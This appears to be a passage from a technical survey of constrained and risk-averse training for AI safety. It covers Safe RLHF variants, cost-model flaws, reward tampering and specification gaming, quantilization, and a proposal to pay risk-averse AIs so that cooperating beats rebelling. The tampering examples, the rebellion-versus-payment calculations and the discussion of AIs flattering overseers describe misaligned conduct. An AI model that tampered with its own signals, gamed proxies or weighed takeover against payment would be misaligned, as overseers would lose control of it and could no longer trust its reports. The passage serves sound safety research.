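They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and wrote new attack prompts before the second and third rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Each round brought new data and newly trained reward and cost models, so the constraint alone doesn't explain the drop. A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, none of the fixed penalties balanced helpfulness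 and harmlessness as well as the multiplier.

In theory, a fixed penalty should work better here than it did for the delivery robot, where no price made the half-and-half mixture the only optimum. The KL term removes that problem. For each λ there is now a single best policy, which gives every response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × exp((R − λC)/β),

where R is the reward score. The average cost then falls smoothly as λ rises. If the robot had β = 0.1 and a reference policy that took each route half the time, it would take the short route on 73% of trips at λ = 90, 50% at λ = 100 and 27% at λ = 110. A weight that Dai and colleagues didn't try might therefore have matched their method.

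Updating the model and λ together can also fail to converge, as it did for the delivery robot. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead fully optimize the model for each value of λ before changing λ. They prove that the result is close to the constrained optimum, with an error that depends on how well the network can represent the ideal policy. Their constraint still applies to an average, measured relative to the reference model.

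### Safety compensation

A limit on average cost can be met even when some responses are unsafe, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. For example, if a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

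Negative costs make this possible. They also invalidate Markov's inequality, which earlier turned a limit on the average into a limit on the probability of high costs. If no response costs less than −m, adding m to every cost restores the inequality in a weaker form:

P(cost ≥ x) ≤ (d + m)/(x + m).

With a budget of d = 0 and m = 10, up to two-thirds of responses can cost 5 or more. As the cost threshold x approaches zero, the bound approaches 1, so it doesn't limit the share of unsafe responses. A negative budget limits that share, so at d = −5, at most half of the responses can be unsafe.

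Peng and colleagues showed the effect in a real model. Its average cost was already below the limit when they began, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the same limit on average cost didn't make it safer, because the constraint was satisfied and the algorithm could optimize mainly for helpfulness.

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with max(C, 0). Every safe response then has zero cost, however harmless it is, so it can't offset an unsafe one, and the average cost is zero only if practically every response is safe. When they trained the same starting model with RePO, the number of unsafe responses fell.

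If a cost is never negative and its budget is zero, no policy can be strictly within the budget, so Slater's condition fails and strong duality may fail too. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, RePO's λ never falls, and it grows as long as any responses are unsafe. The theorem behind the method lets λ grow without limit, but the implementation caps it, so the reward for some harmful responses may still exceed the penalty. A language model also normally gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so it can't meet the strict condition exactly on any prompt that has a harmful answer.

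The table gives results for Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. Helpfulness is the change in average reward score.

| Model | Training | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
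| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Llama3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost well below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its responses had a positive cost. RePO reduced this share to 9%. It also reached a lower average cost than Safe RLHF, especially on Llama3.2-3B, so a stricter limit for Safe RLHF would have made the test fairer. The experiment with the model that already met the limit is better evidence for the rectified cost.

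GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe than the cost model did. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, most of which differed. But the cost model in the table also guided training, so it isn't an independent check.

### A safety test before release

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples during training and gives no assurance that the finished model meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one in two steps. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains against a pessimistic constraint,

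average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d,

where K is a deliberately inflated allowance for sampling error. The inflation is there because a model that training has repeatedly checked against the same data tends to look safer than it is.

The second step tests the trained model on prompts that training didn't use. If n responses have an average cost of C̄ and a standard deviation of s, the model passes when

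C̄ + t·s/√n ≤ d.

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for a large sample at δ = 0.1. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. The designer can then go back to an earlier model.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of data, the procedure does not return a model whose expected cost is above d. This guarantee assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large samples, and that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

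Even so, the probability that a model which passes is over budget can exceed δ. If training always produced a model barely over budget, about 10% of these models would pass the test at δ = 0.1, and every model that passed would be over budget.

The test also allows safety compensation. Suppose half of a model's responses have a cost of −10, the other half have a cost of 5, and the budget is zero. The standard deviation is 7.5, so with 4,000 test responses the allowance for error is only 0.15. Because the true average is −2.5, the model passes practically every time, although half its responses are unsafe. More test data makes the estimate of the average more precise but does not change this result.

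Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. Their cost model classified 97% to 99% of each model's responses as safe. GPT-4 compared their Llama3.2-3B's responses with Safe RLHF's on 100 prompts and judged them less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties.

In 30 runs testing its guarantee on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model over budget. This gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the guaranteed limit of 10%, but the runs weren't fully independent because they resampled the same data. Every trained model passed HC-RLHF's test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject a model that exceeded the budget. In a comparison on Llama3.2-3B, with a single run per budget, HC-RLHF and the other method both met budgets of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

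HC-RLHF's cost model learned only from rankings, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. The ranking loss depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding the same number to every cost would leave it unchanged. This training therefore doesn't make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe, which makes a certificate that the average cost is below zero harder to interpret.

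### Comparing whole cost distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method that aims to control more than the average cost. RAD compares the new model's cost distribution with the reference model's. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed. If the new model's Q(q) is no higher than the reference model's at every q, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance, then the new model exceeds any given cost threshold no more often than the reference model does.

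Dominance also lowers, or at least doesn't raise, every spectral risk measure. These are weighted averages of the quantiles,

∫ w(q) Q(q) dq,

where the weights w(q) sum to 1 and never decrease toward the worse outcomes. Equal weights give the mean, and equal weights on only the worst fraction α give CVaR. Other choices rise gradually, so a designer can pay more attention to bad responses without ignoring ordinary ones.

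However, the constraint in RAD doesn't enforce dominance. It requires

∫ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

which adds up the improvements and ignores every quantile that got worse. Suppose all of the reference model's responses cost 0, while the new model's cost −20 half the time and 100 the other half. With equal weights the improvements sum to 10, which satisfies the value of κ used in the experiments. Yet the average cost has risen from 0 to 40, so even an ordinary limit on the average would have rejected this model.

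The reduction in a spectral risk measure equals the weighted sum of improvements across quantiles minus the weighted sum of deteriorations. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the sum of deteriorations is zero, and report that it typically approaches zero near the end of training. If every quantile has some weight, requiring that sum to be zero would enforce dominance directly.

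Even true stochastic dominance would not guarantee that the new model is at least as safe on every prompt. Suppose the reference model's responses to two prompts have costs of −5 and 5, and the new model's have costs of 5 and −6. The new costs are stochastically smaller, but the first prompt now gets an unsafe response instead of a safe one.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B. On BeaverTails prompts, the cost model scored 55% of the reference model's responses as safe and 93% of Safe RLHF's. The table shows RAD's results with different weights. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

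| Weights | Safe on BeaverTails | HarmBench: wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench: losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (mean) | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| One quantile (VaR) | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| Worst fraction (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Linear | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% | 20% |
| Power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Wang | 96% | 25% | 26% |

The paper describes RAD as consistently safer than Safe RLHF on BeaverTails, but the versions with equal weights and VaR weights had a lower share of safe responses than Safe RLHF. The version with CVaR weights had the highest share. It also had a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, a trade-off that designers accept when they choose CVaR weights.

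On HarmBench, most versions that emphasize bad outcomes had a modest advantage, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between the three training runs. Counting wins also doesn't measure how harmful the worst responses were, so these results provide little evidence about the tail that RAD should control.

Two other approaches use CVaR directly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that maximizes the average reward over the worst fraction α of responses. As with the robot's return, this helps only with harms that lower the reward. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) limits the CVaR of any chosen measure of harm without retraining the model, with a guarantee that holds for a finite sample.

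### A fixed penalty and another cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed penalty, but charge it only when the average cost is over budget. Training maximizes

average reward − λ · max(average cost − d, 0).

At the exact optimum, the average cost exceeds d by at most v if λ is at least the range of possible rewards divided by v. With a larger overrun, the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. Pandit and colleagues state the condition with the largest absolute reward instead of the range, which can be too small by a factor of two if rewards can take either sign. They chose a moderate λ by experiment, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this bound for their trained model.

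Unlike RePO, this method takes the maximum after averaging, so it limits only the average cost. But its costs come from a classifier and lie between 0 and 1, so Markov's inequality applies again. If the average cost is at most 0.05, for example, at most 10% of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or more.

They chose a classifier because they see a flaw in cost models that learn from rankings. A prompt with k responses yields k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero merely because other responses are safer. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" even in refusals.

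Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the new classifier scored 786 as safe, while the older cost model scored only 94 as safe. Human experts agreed that 714 of the 786 were safe, so the older model must have scored at least 620 safe responses as unsafe. The same responses could therefore easily meet a cost limit under one model and exceed it under the other, so a budget is meaningful only for a specified cost model.

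On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get around a model's safety training, the new model gave 106 safe responses and the Safe RLHF model gave 22. The researchers scored these responses with the new classifier, which favors the model trained with it. Human raters compared the two models on 1,172 prompts and preferred the new model's responses for harmlessness 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The new method changed both the penalty and the cost model, so these results don't show which of the two helped.

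### One response to one user

All the trained models so far have limits or objectives that average over prompts. Harm can therefore be concentrated in a few prompts, as with the robot's trips near a school. If 1% of responses are unsafe overall, every response on a topic that makes up 1% of the prompts could be unsafe. Someone who sends only jailbreak prompts isn't drawing from the designer's distribution, so the average doesn't limit how often that person receives unsafe responses.

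Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the cost limit after training. They leave the model unchanged, sample several responses to each prompt and pick the one with the highest R − λC. Because the average cost falls as λ rises, they can find λ with a simple search on a small set of calibration prompts. In their experiments, values of λ below the chosen one exceeded the limit, and values above it reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still achieved the best overall balance between helpfulness and safety. The method takes less computation than retraining, but it limits only the average cost, and the limit may not hold if users' prompts differ from the calibration set.

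When GPT-4o-mini rated the selected responses, its scores hardly changed with λ, even at λ = 0. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in evaluation. That explanation is plausible, but GPT-4o-mini's scores would also hardly change if λ mainly improved the cost model's score rather than safety.

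*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that aims to constrain the cost of each individual response. It scores the response as the model writes it and tracks the remaining cost budget. Costs can't be negative, so a harmless passage can't offset a harmful one. The method applies an infinite penalty once the budget runs out, so any policy with a finite expected penalty stays within budget with probability 1.

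The implementation uses a large finite penalty and searches a limited number of continuations, so it can miss a safe continuation. The measured safety rate was 91.04% on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which had already gone through three rounds of Safe RLHF. Even the theoretical guarantee covers only the cost score. In the comparison by Pandit and colleagues, human experts judged that between 6% and 9% of the responses either cost model had scored as safe were unsafe.

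## When the cost signal, the model or the test distribution is wrong

All the guarantees so far limit measured cost in an environment that behaves as the designer assumed. How well they limit actual harm depends on the kind of error in the cost signal or the model.

Suppose the delivery robot's collision detector misses a fixed fraction m of collisions, whatever the robot does. The measured collision rate is then 1 − m times the true rate, so a limit of d on the measured rate limits the true rate to

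d/(1−m).

With d = 0.005 and m = 0.2, the robot hits someone on at most one trip in 160. A designer who knows m can correct for it by lowering the budget to 0.004.

The bound fails if the robot's behavior affects m. Suppose a second short route runs through a loading yard, where the detector never works. Both short routes return 100 and have a collision probability of 0.01. The budget allows the street route on half of all trips and the yard on every trip, so the best policy within the budget always goes through the yard. Its measured cost is 0 and its true cost is 0.01. Testing the detector beforehand might not reveal the problem. If the test policy took short routes but entered the yard on only 1% of trips, the detector would miss about 1% of collisions during the test but all of them after training.

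A run with no measured cost satisfies every kind of limit, so it doesn't help to use a smaller α or to require that the limit hold at every step with probability 1.

### Harms that the cost omits or misprices

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. They drew a true reward function at random and optimized a series of proxy rewards that differed from it more and more. In 19.3% of experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, and it includes drops of any size.

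Their explanation is that return is linear in visit frequencies, so each reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, following it raises both returns at first. But the environment allows only some combinations of frequencies. When the policy eventually reaches the edge of that set, it can raise the proxy return only by moving along the edge, which may lower the true return.

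If designers know an upper bound on the angle between the two directions, they can stop training before the return falls under any reward function within that angle. In the experiments, stopping early prevented every drop in return but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the assumed angle is too small, stopping early may do no better than full optimization.

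In a comment on the team's blog post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that real failures come from proxies that break down completely in some situations, not from proxies that are slightly wrong everywhere. If a proxy is always within ε of the true value, optimizing it loses at most 2ε. Likewise, if every policy's measured cost is within ε of its true cost, a budget of d on measured cost limits the true cost to d + ε. One of the researchers replied that the angle they use to compare rewards gives equal weight to all states and actions. Two rewards can therefore agree wherever a particular policy usually goes and still be far apart by this measure.

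A low average error in the reward signal protects an agent much less than a low error in every state. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that false rewards in two states can be enough to ruin an agent's performance. In their worst case with 1,000 states, the signal is accurate in 998, yet the agent loses 0.999 per step out of a possible 1 because it settles in a state whose reward is false. An agent that knows some rewards may be false can do just as badly if it has no way to find out which ones.

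Separating cost from reward makes the policy less sensitive to small, uniform errors in the cost signal when the penalty is near the break-even point. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 101, just above the robot's break-even value of 100. If the detector misses 2% of collisions at random, the effective penalty falls to about 99, and the robot switches from never taking the short route to always taking it. Under a collision budget of 0.005, the same error raises the collision rate only to 0.0051.

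It doesn't help with the loading yard, where the robot would also ignore a penalty of any size. Ray and colleagues argue that dividing instructions into what to do and what to avoid gives a learning algorithm useful structure, so it may need less data to learn what is unsafe. That could reduce errors in a learned cost, but optimization can still exploit those that remain.

### An agent that can change the signal

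The detector in the loading yard had its blind spot before training, but an agent may also be able to create one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between changing the reward function itself, for example by rewriting its program, and giving it false inputs. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. In another, a robot is rewarded for the diamonds it sees, so it tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

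The delivery robot could meet its cost limit in the same way, by covering its collision detector before each trip. A stricter budget would increase the reward it gains by doing this. If the reward ignores collisions, a budget of 0.01 already allows the short route on every trip, so covering the detector gains nothing. Covering it gains half a point per trip with a budget of 0.005, and a full point with a budget of zero.

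One remedy that Everitt and colleagues analyze is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing directly from rewriting the function, because the old version still scores the outcome. But an agent that foresees how a new function would change its later actions has a reason to protect the old one, even from the designer's corrections. The agent can avoid this incentive by planning as if its current function would guide all its later actions. The argument assumes that the function's contents don't directly affect the environment and that its output depends only on the state.

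This remedy doesn't stop the robot from covering its detector, which leaves the cost function unchanged and falsifies only its input. To prevent this, the designer can calculate cost from the robot's own estimate of what happened instead of from the raw sensor reading. If the robot's model predicts collisions on 1% of short trips with or without a cover, covering the detector doesn't lower the expected cost. This works only if the cost function interprets the robot's estimates correctly and the robot's observations sometimes reveal real collisions. A model that learns only from the detector isn't trained to represent the collisions the detector misses.

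These arguments concern what an agent would gain by tampering if it planned well for the stated objective. They don't guarantee that training produces an agent with that objective.

Some outside evidence is necessary. Everitt and colleagues (2017) proved that if any reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any true reward function R can be replaced with 1 − R, and some other corruption will produce the same observations. The agent therefore behaves identically in both cases, and any change in its behavior that raises the true reward in one case lowers it by the same amount in the other.

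The paper proposes letting the agent learn about a state from other places. If at most k places give false reports, the majority of more than 2k reports about the same state will be correct. A single report from a place known to be reliable is also enough. For the robot, the reports could come from street cameras, pedestrians and inspections at the depot. These three sources are enough if at most one is false and the robot can't tamper with a second.

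### Limits that hold across several environments

The environment can also differ from the model. A robust CMDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a set 𝒫 of possible ones. In terms of costs, the definition in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* requires

max over P in 𝒫 of C_P(π) ≤ d,

where C_P(π) is the policy's expected cost under P. Among the policies that meet this limit, training looks for the one with the highest worst-case return. If the real environment belongs to 𝒫, its expected cost is within budget. The set can include hazards that the main model gives zero probability, such as ice, which a limit on CVaR can't cover. But the designer has to think of them first.

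The price depends on how large the set is. Suppose the short route has ten crossings, and the main model gives each a collision probability of 0.001. With a budget of 0.005 expected collisions per trip, and a reward that ignores collisions, the robot can do the following:

| Assumption about the crossings | Worst-case expected collisions, short route | Trips allowed on the short route | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
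| All have probability 0.001 | 0.010 | 50% | 99.50 |
| At most one has probability 0.002 | 0.011 | 45% | 99.45 |
| Any number may have probability 0.002 | 0.020 | 25% | 99.25 |

The last row corresponds to a common assumption called rectangularity, which lets the worst case vary independently for every state and action (*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, 2020). This makes dynamic programming easier, but it protects against combinations of worst cases that may never occur. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) describes an alternative in which a few shared factors drive all the uncertainty, as rain might affect every crossing. It also mentions a chance-constrained approach, which responds to the criticism that robust problems are too restrictive.

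Policies that satisfy robust limits are also harder to compute. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) proposed combining the constrained and robust frameworks and used a Lagrangian method, but strong duality can fail when the limit must hold in several environments. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) avoids the Lagrange multiplier by treating the objective as a cost and setting a target for it. It then looks for the policy that minimizes the worst overrun of the target or any budget. If that overrun is zero or less, the target is achievable. The policy found for the lowest achievable target is optimal.

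### Uncertainty about the environment or the reward

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes risk due to limited knowledge of the environment from risk due to chance within it. More data reduces only the first kind of risk.

Suppose the short route either has an independent 1% chance of a collision on each trip, or has a 99% chance of being always safe and a 1% chance of causing a collision on every trip. For a single trip, the two cases have the same collision probability and the same CVaR. Over 1,000 trips, both have an expected total of ten collisions, but the CVaR of the total at α = 0.05 is about 17 in the first case and 200 in the second. If the robot abandons the route after its first collision, it can have at most one collision there in the second case.

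A robust limit protects against uncertainty about the environment, but it still averages over the randomness within each candidate environment. Rigter also points out that it can sacrifice performance in most cases to guard against a highly unlikely one. The thesis proposes maximizing the CVaR of return for an agent that starts with a probability for each possible environment and updates these probabilities as it learns. This covers both uncertainty about the environment and randomness within it, if the starting probabilities are reasonable.

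A designer can treat the reward function as uncertain too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that the written reward leads to good behavior in the training environment, but not necessarily elsewhere. In its example, a robot trains on maps with dirt, grass and a target, and then encounters lava. Because the training maps contained no lava, a reward function that penalizes lava explains the designer's choice as well as one that ignores it, so both remain plausible.

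Maximizing the average over plausible reward functions is the same as maximizing their mean, so it isn't risk-averse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample several plausible functions and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. The robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions of the task, and also when it had only raw measurements and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier first assigned every cell to one of the three known terrains. The classifier's output isn't a linear function of the raw measurements, which made the uncertainty about the reward harder to estimate.

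The worst case also depends on a reference point. Adding a constant to a reward function may not change the best route under that function, but it can change which function gives the worst case. The best results came from measuring each reward against the behavior expected in training, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map. A cost with a meaningful zero avoids this problem, but a cost model trained only on rankings, like HC-RLHF's, has no such zero.

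CVaR is a less extreme rule that averages over the worst fraction α of plausible reward functions, weighted by their probability. Suppose crossing an unfamiliar surface saves 5 points, but there is a 4% chance that the designer would consider it a loss of 100. The expected gain is 1, so a robot that maximizes the average crosses. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 4% with a net value of −95 and another 1% with a value of 5. Their average is −75, so a robot that maximizes CVaR avoids the surface.

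If the probability of the 100-point loss were 0.01%, the CVaR would be 4.8 and the robot would cross. The worst-case rule would still forbid crossing if the sample included that possibility. Neither rule helps if the prior includes neither the true reward function nor anything close to it. Risk aversion can also make the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be important.

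### Staying close to a safe policy

Quantilization doesn't need a list of possible reward functions, but it does need a base policy that is already safe. The agent ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. An action here can be a complete plan for a run. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any cost that is never negative,

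expected cost ≤ (base policy's expected cost)/q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Jessica Taylor's work on the method, gives the example of q = 0.1, where the expected cost is at most ten times the base policy's. The agent doesn't need to know or measure the cost. If human couriers hit someone on one trip in 100,000, a robot that picks from the top 10% of their plans hits someone on at most one trip in 10,000. If the couriers hit someone on one trip in 1,000, the limit is one in 100, the same rate as always taking the short route.

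This also limits how far a policy can exploit the detector's blind spot. Suppose the couriers use the loading yard on 1% of trips, and the robot would collide on 1% of its trips there. With q = 0.1, the robot uses the yard on at most 10% of trips, which adds at most 0.001 unmeasured collisions per trip. If its measured cost is within a budget of 0.005, its true collision rate is at most 0.006.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization for the same maximum increase in any action's probability. This is because all the unknown cost could lie in the action whose probability rises most. For the same reason, a strategy has no guarantee if it uses an action the base policy never takes.

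Quantilization's guarantee requires the cost to have a lower limit. If some of the base policy's actions can have arbitrarily large hidden benefits, these can offset equally large hidden harms from other actions in the policy's average cost, and quantilization may select the harmful actions. Carey proves that without this limit, only imitating the base policy has any guarantee.

The fraction q has to apply to whole runs. If the agent picks from the top 10% separately at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely. To keep the factor for the whole run at 10, it would have to choose from the top 79% at every step, which leaves little room for improvement.

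The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues applies the same idea to corrupted rewards. Suppose a fraction f of states have false rewards, and the agent picks a state at random among those with an observed reward of at least 1 − √f. If at least a fraction √f of all states qualify, the chance of picking one with a false reward is at most f/√f, or √f. The expected true reward is then at least (1 − √f)². For f = 0.001, the loss is at most about 0.06 per step, compared with nearly 1 for an agent that maximizes observed reward. The bound also assumes that the agent can stay in any state it chooses. It is a weak safety guarantee, since the chance of settling in a state with a false reward can still be about 3%.

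Carey tested quantilization on three games with flawed rewards, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. Agents that maximized the flawed reward exploited it in all three games. One that was rewarded for leaning forward fell over instead of walking. The quantilizers, networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, did better on the true objective than the maximizing agents. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in the walking task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games.

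The theorem didn't predict this pattern. It applied only to a pinball game, where the hidden part of the objective could only lower the score, and quantilization didn't beat imitation in that game. The networks also only approximated the ideal quantilizer, so the bound on its cost didn't strictly cover them. A reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

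## Training models to be risk-averse

Training a robot to maximize CVaR, the average over its worst outcomes, makes caution part of the training objective, but the trained robot may still lack any general caution. The delivery robot could learn to avoid the short route by memorizing the map, and the objective doesn't determine how it would treat an unfamiliar gamble in another city.

Language models can also be trained to be risk-averse. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to do better on the prompts where its reward is lowest, and the trained model earned more reward on those prompts than the alternatives did. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* makes the level of caution an input, so a user can change it after training. Both papers define risk in terms of a reward score, and neither result implies that the model would choose a safe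 bet over a risky one.

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training models that are themselves risk-averse. They worry that misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, might rebel to achieve them. If such an AI values a modest payment nearly as much as control of the world, it has little reason to gamble on rebellion.

### Risk aversion in resources

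Resources are things like money and computing power, which help with almost any goal. Thornley and MacAskill want each extra unit to matter less to the AI than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average. The utility function they recommend is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−βw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and β sets its degree of caution. This is exponential utility, applied to gains instead of costs. With β = 0.01, the $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble 0.316, so the AI takes the $40. It would prefer the gamble to any sure amount below about $38.

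Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because the AI's choices don't depend on how rich it is. An extra v dollars multiplies e^(−βw) by e^(−βv) in every outcome, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. A trainer can therefore tell which choice is correct without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns.

The utility also never exceeds 1, however large the prize. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning unlimited resources and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is more than 0.5, which takes about $394. More generally, if p is the probability of payment and q the probability of a successful rebellion, the payment must exceed

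(1/β) ln(p/(p − q)).

At p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the minimum payment is only $81. If q is as high as p, no payment is enough. A risk-neutral AI with the same 50% chance would require more than half the universe, even if payment were certain.

Maximizing CVaR would not have this effect. At α = 0.05, cooperation and rebellion both have a CVaR of zero, because each has more than a 5% chance of leaving the AI with nothing, so no payment could make cooperation look better than rebellion. At α = 0.6, the worst 60% of outcomes include some successful rebellions, so a large enough prize makes rebellion look better. CARA instead averages utility over all outcomes, using a utility function that limits how much the largest prizes count.

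CARA also differs from a cost limit because it gives the AI an incentive but doesn't limit how much harm the AI can do. The AI will still rebel if it thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay it.

### The argument for paying AIs

The proposal depends on five premises:

1. A misaligned AI that gets nothing from cooperating has little to lose by rebelling. Payments that it can spend on its own goals, subject to some vetting, give it something to lose.
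2. If the AI is risk-averse enough, small payments are sufficient, provided it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.
3. Some very capable AIs will meet that condition. Before any AI is nearly certain of winning, there will be weaker ones that suspect tests and monitoring, and developers can build a record of keeping their promises.
4. These AIs can do valuable work, including safety research.
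5. Developers can instill this preference through small gambles, and it will carry over to a real chance of taking over the world.

The second premise would hold even if β were much smaller than assumed. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. If β were 10,000 times smaller, the wage would be about $1,000 a day, which a highly capable AI could easily earn. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an AI with β above about 0.07 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

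### Objections to the deal

Thornley and MacAskill accept that even a risk-averse AI would rebel if it were almost certain to win. In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a commenter, Ryan, argued that risk aversion might therefore only delay takeover attempts until they are likely to succeed. A bolder AI might try early and fail, which would give people compelling evidence of the danger. Thornley replied that even a bolder AI would need a real chance of success before it tried, and that risk-averse AIs could provide evidence more safely. For example, someone could give a risk-averse AI $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it obeyed. Ryan still expected a failed takeover to convince far more people, but guessed that risk-averse AIs would be better overall. Disobedience in Thornley's test seems like weaker evidence than a failed takeover, since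 models also disobey instructions for mundane reasons.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* asked whether paying AIs to reveal misalignment would reward them for being misaligned. The reply was that the AI receives the money first, whether or not it confesses, and then reveals its goals by how it spends the money.

A harder problem is work that people can't check, such as research on how to align a more powerful AI. Alex Mallen objected that "You can only elicit work exactly as good as you can measure". Steven Byrnes made a related point in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*. If people pay whenever a plan convinces them, the AI earns money by telling them what they want to hear. The AI then has to prefer honest advice to rebellion without being paid for the honesty, and it won't if people are unlikely to follow the advice.

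Thornley proposes separating the two payments. The AI receives a wage as long as it follows instructions and nobody catches it misbehaving, whether or not people accept its plan. It also receives a bonus later if people survive and eventually judge the work to be good. In the earlier example, the bonus would have to be about $633 if the AI had to wait five years. This gives the AI a reason to do good work that nobody can yet recognize, but only if it believes that people will eventually be able to tell good work from bad. Thornley and MacAskill say that payment for good work must be more likely than either a successful rebellion or payment for bad work. This condition is much harder to meet than the one for ordinary cooperation, because people might never discover that a convincing plan is flawed.

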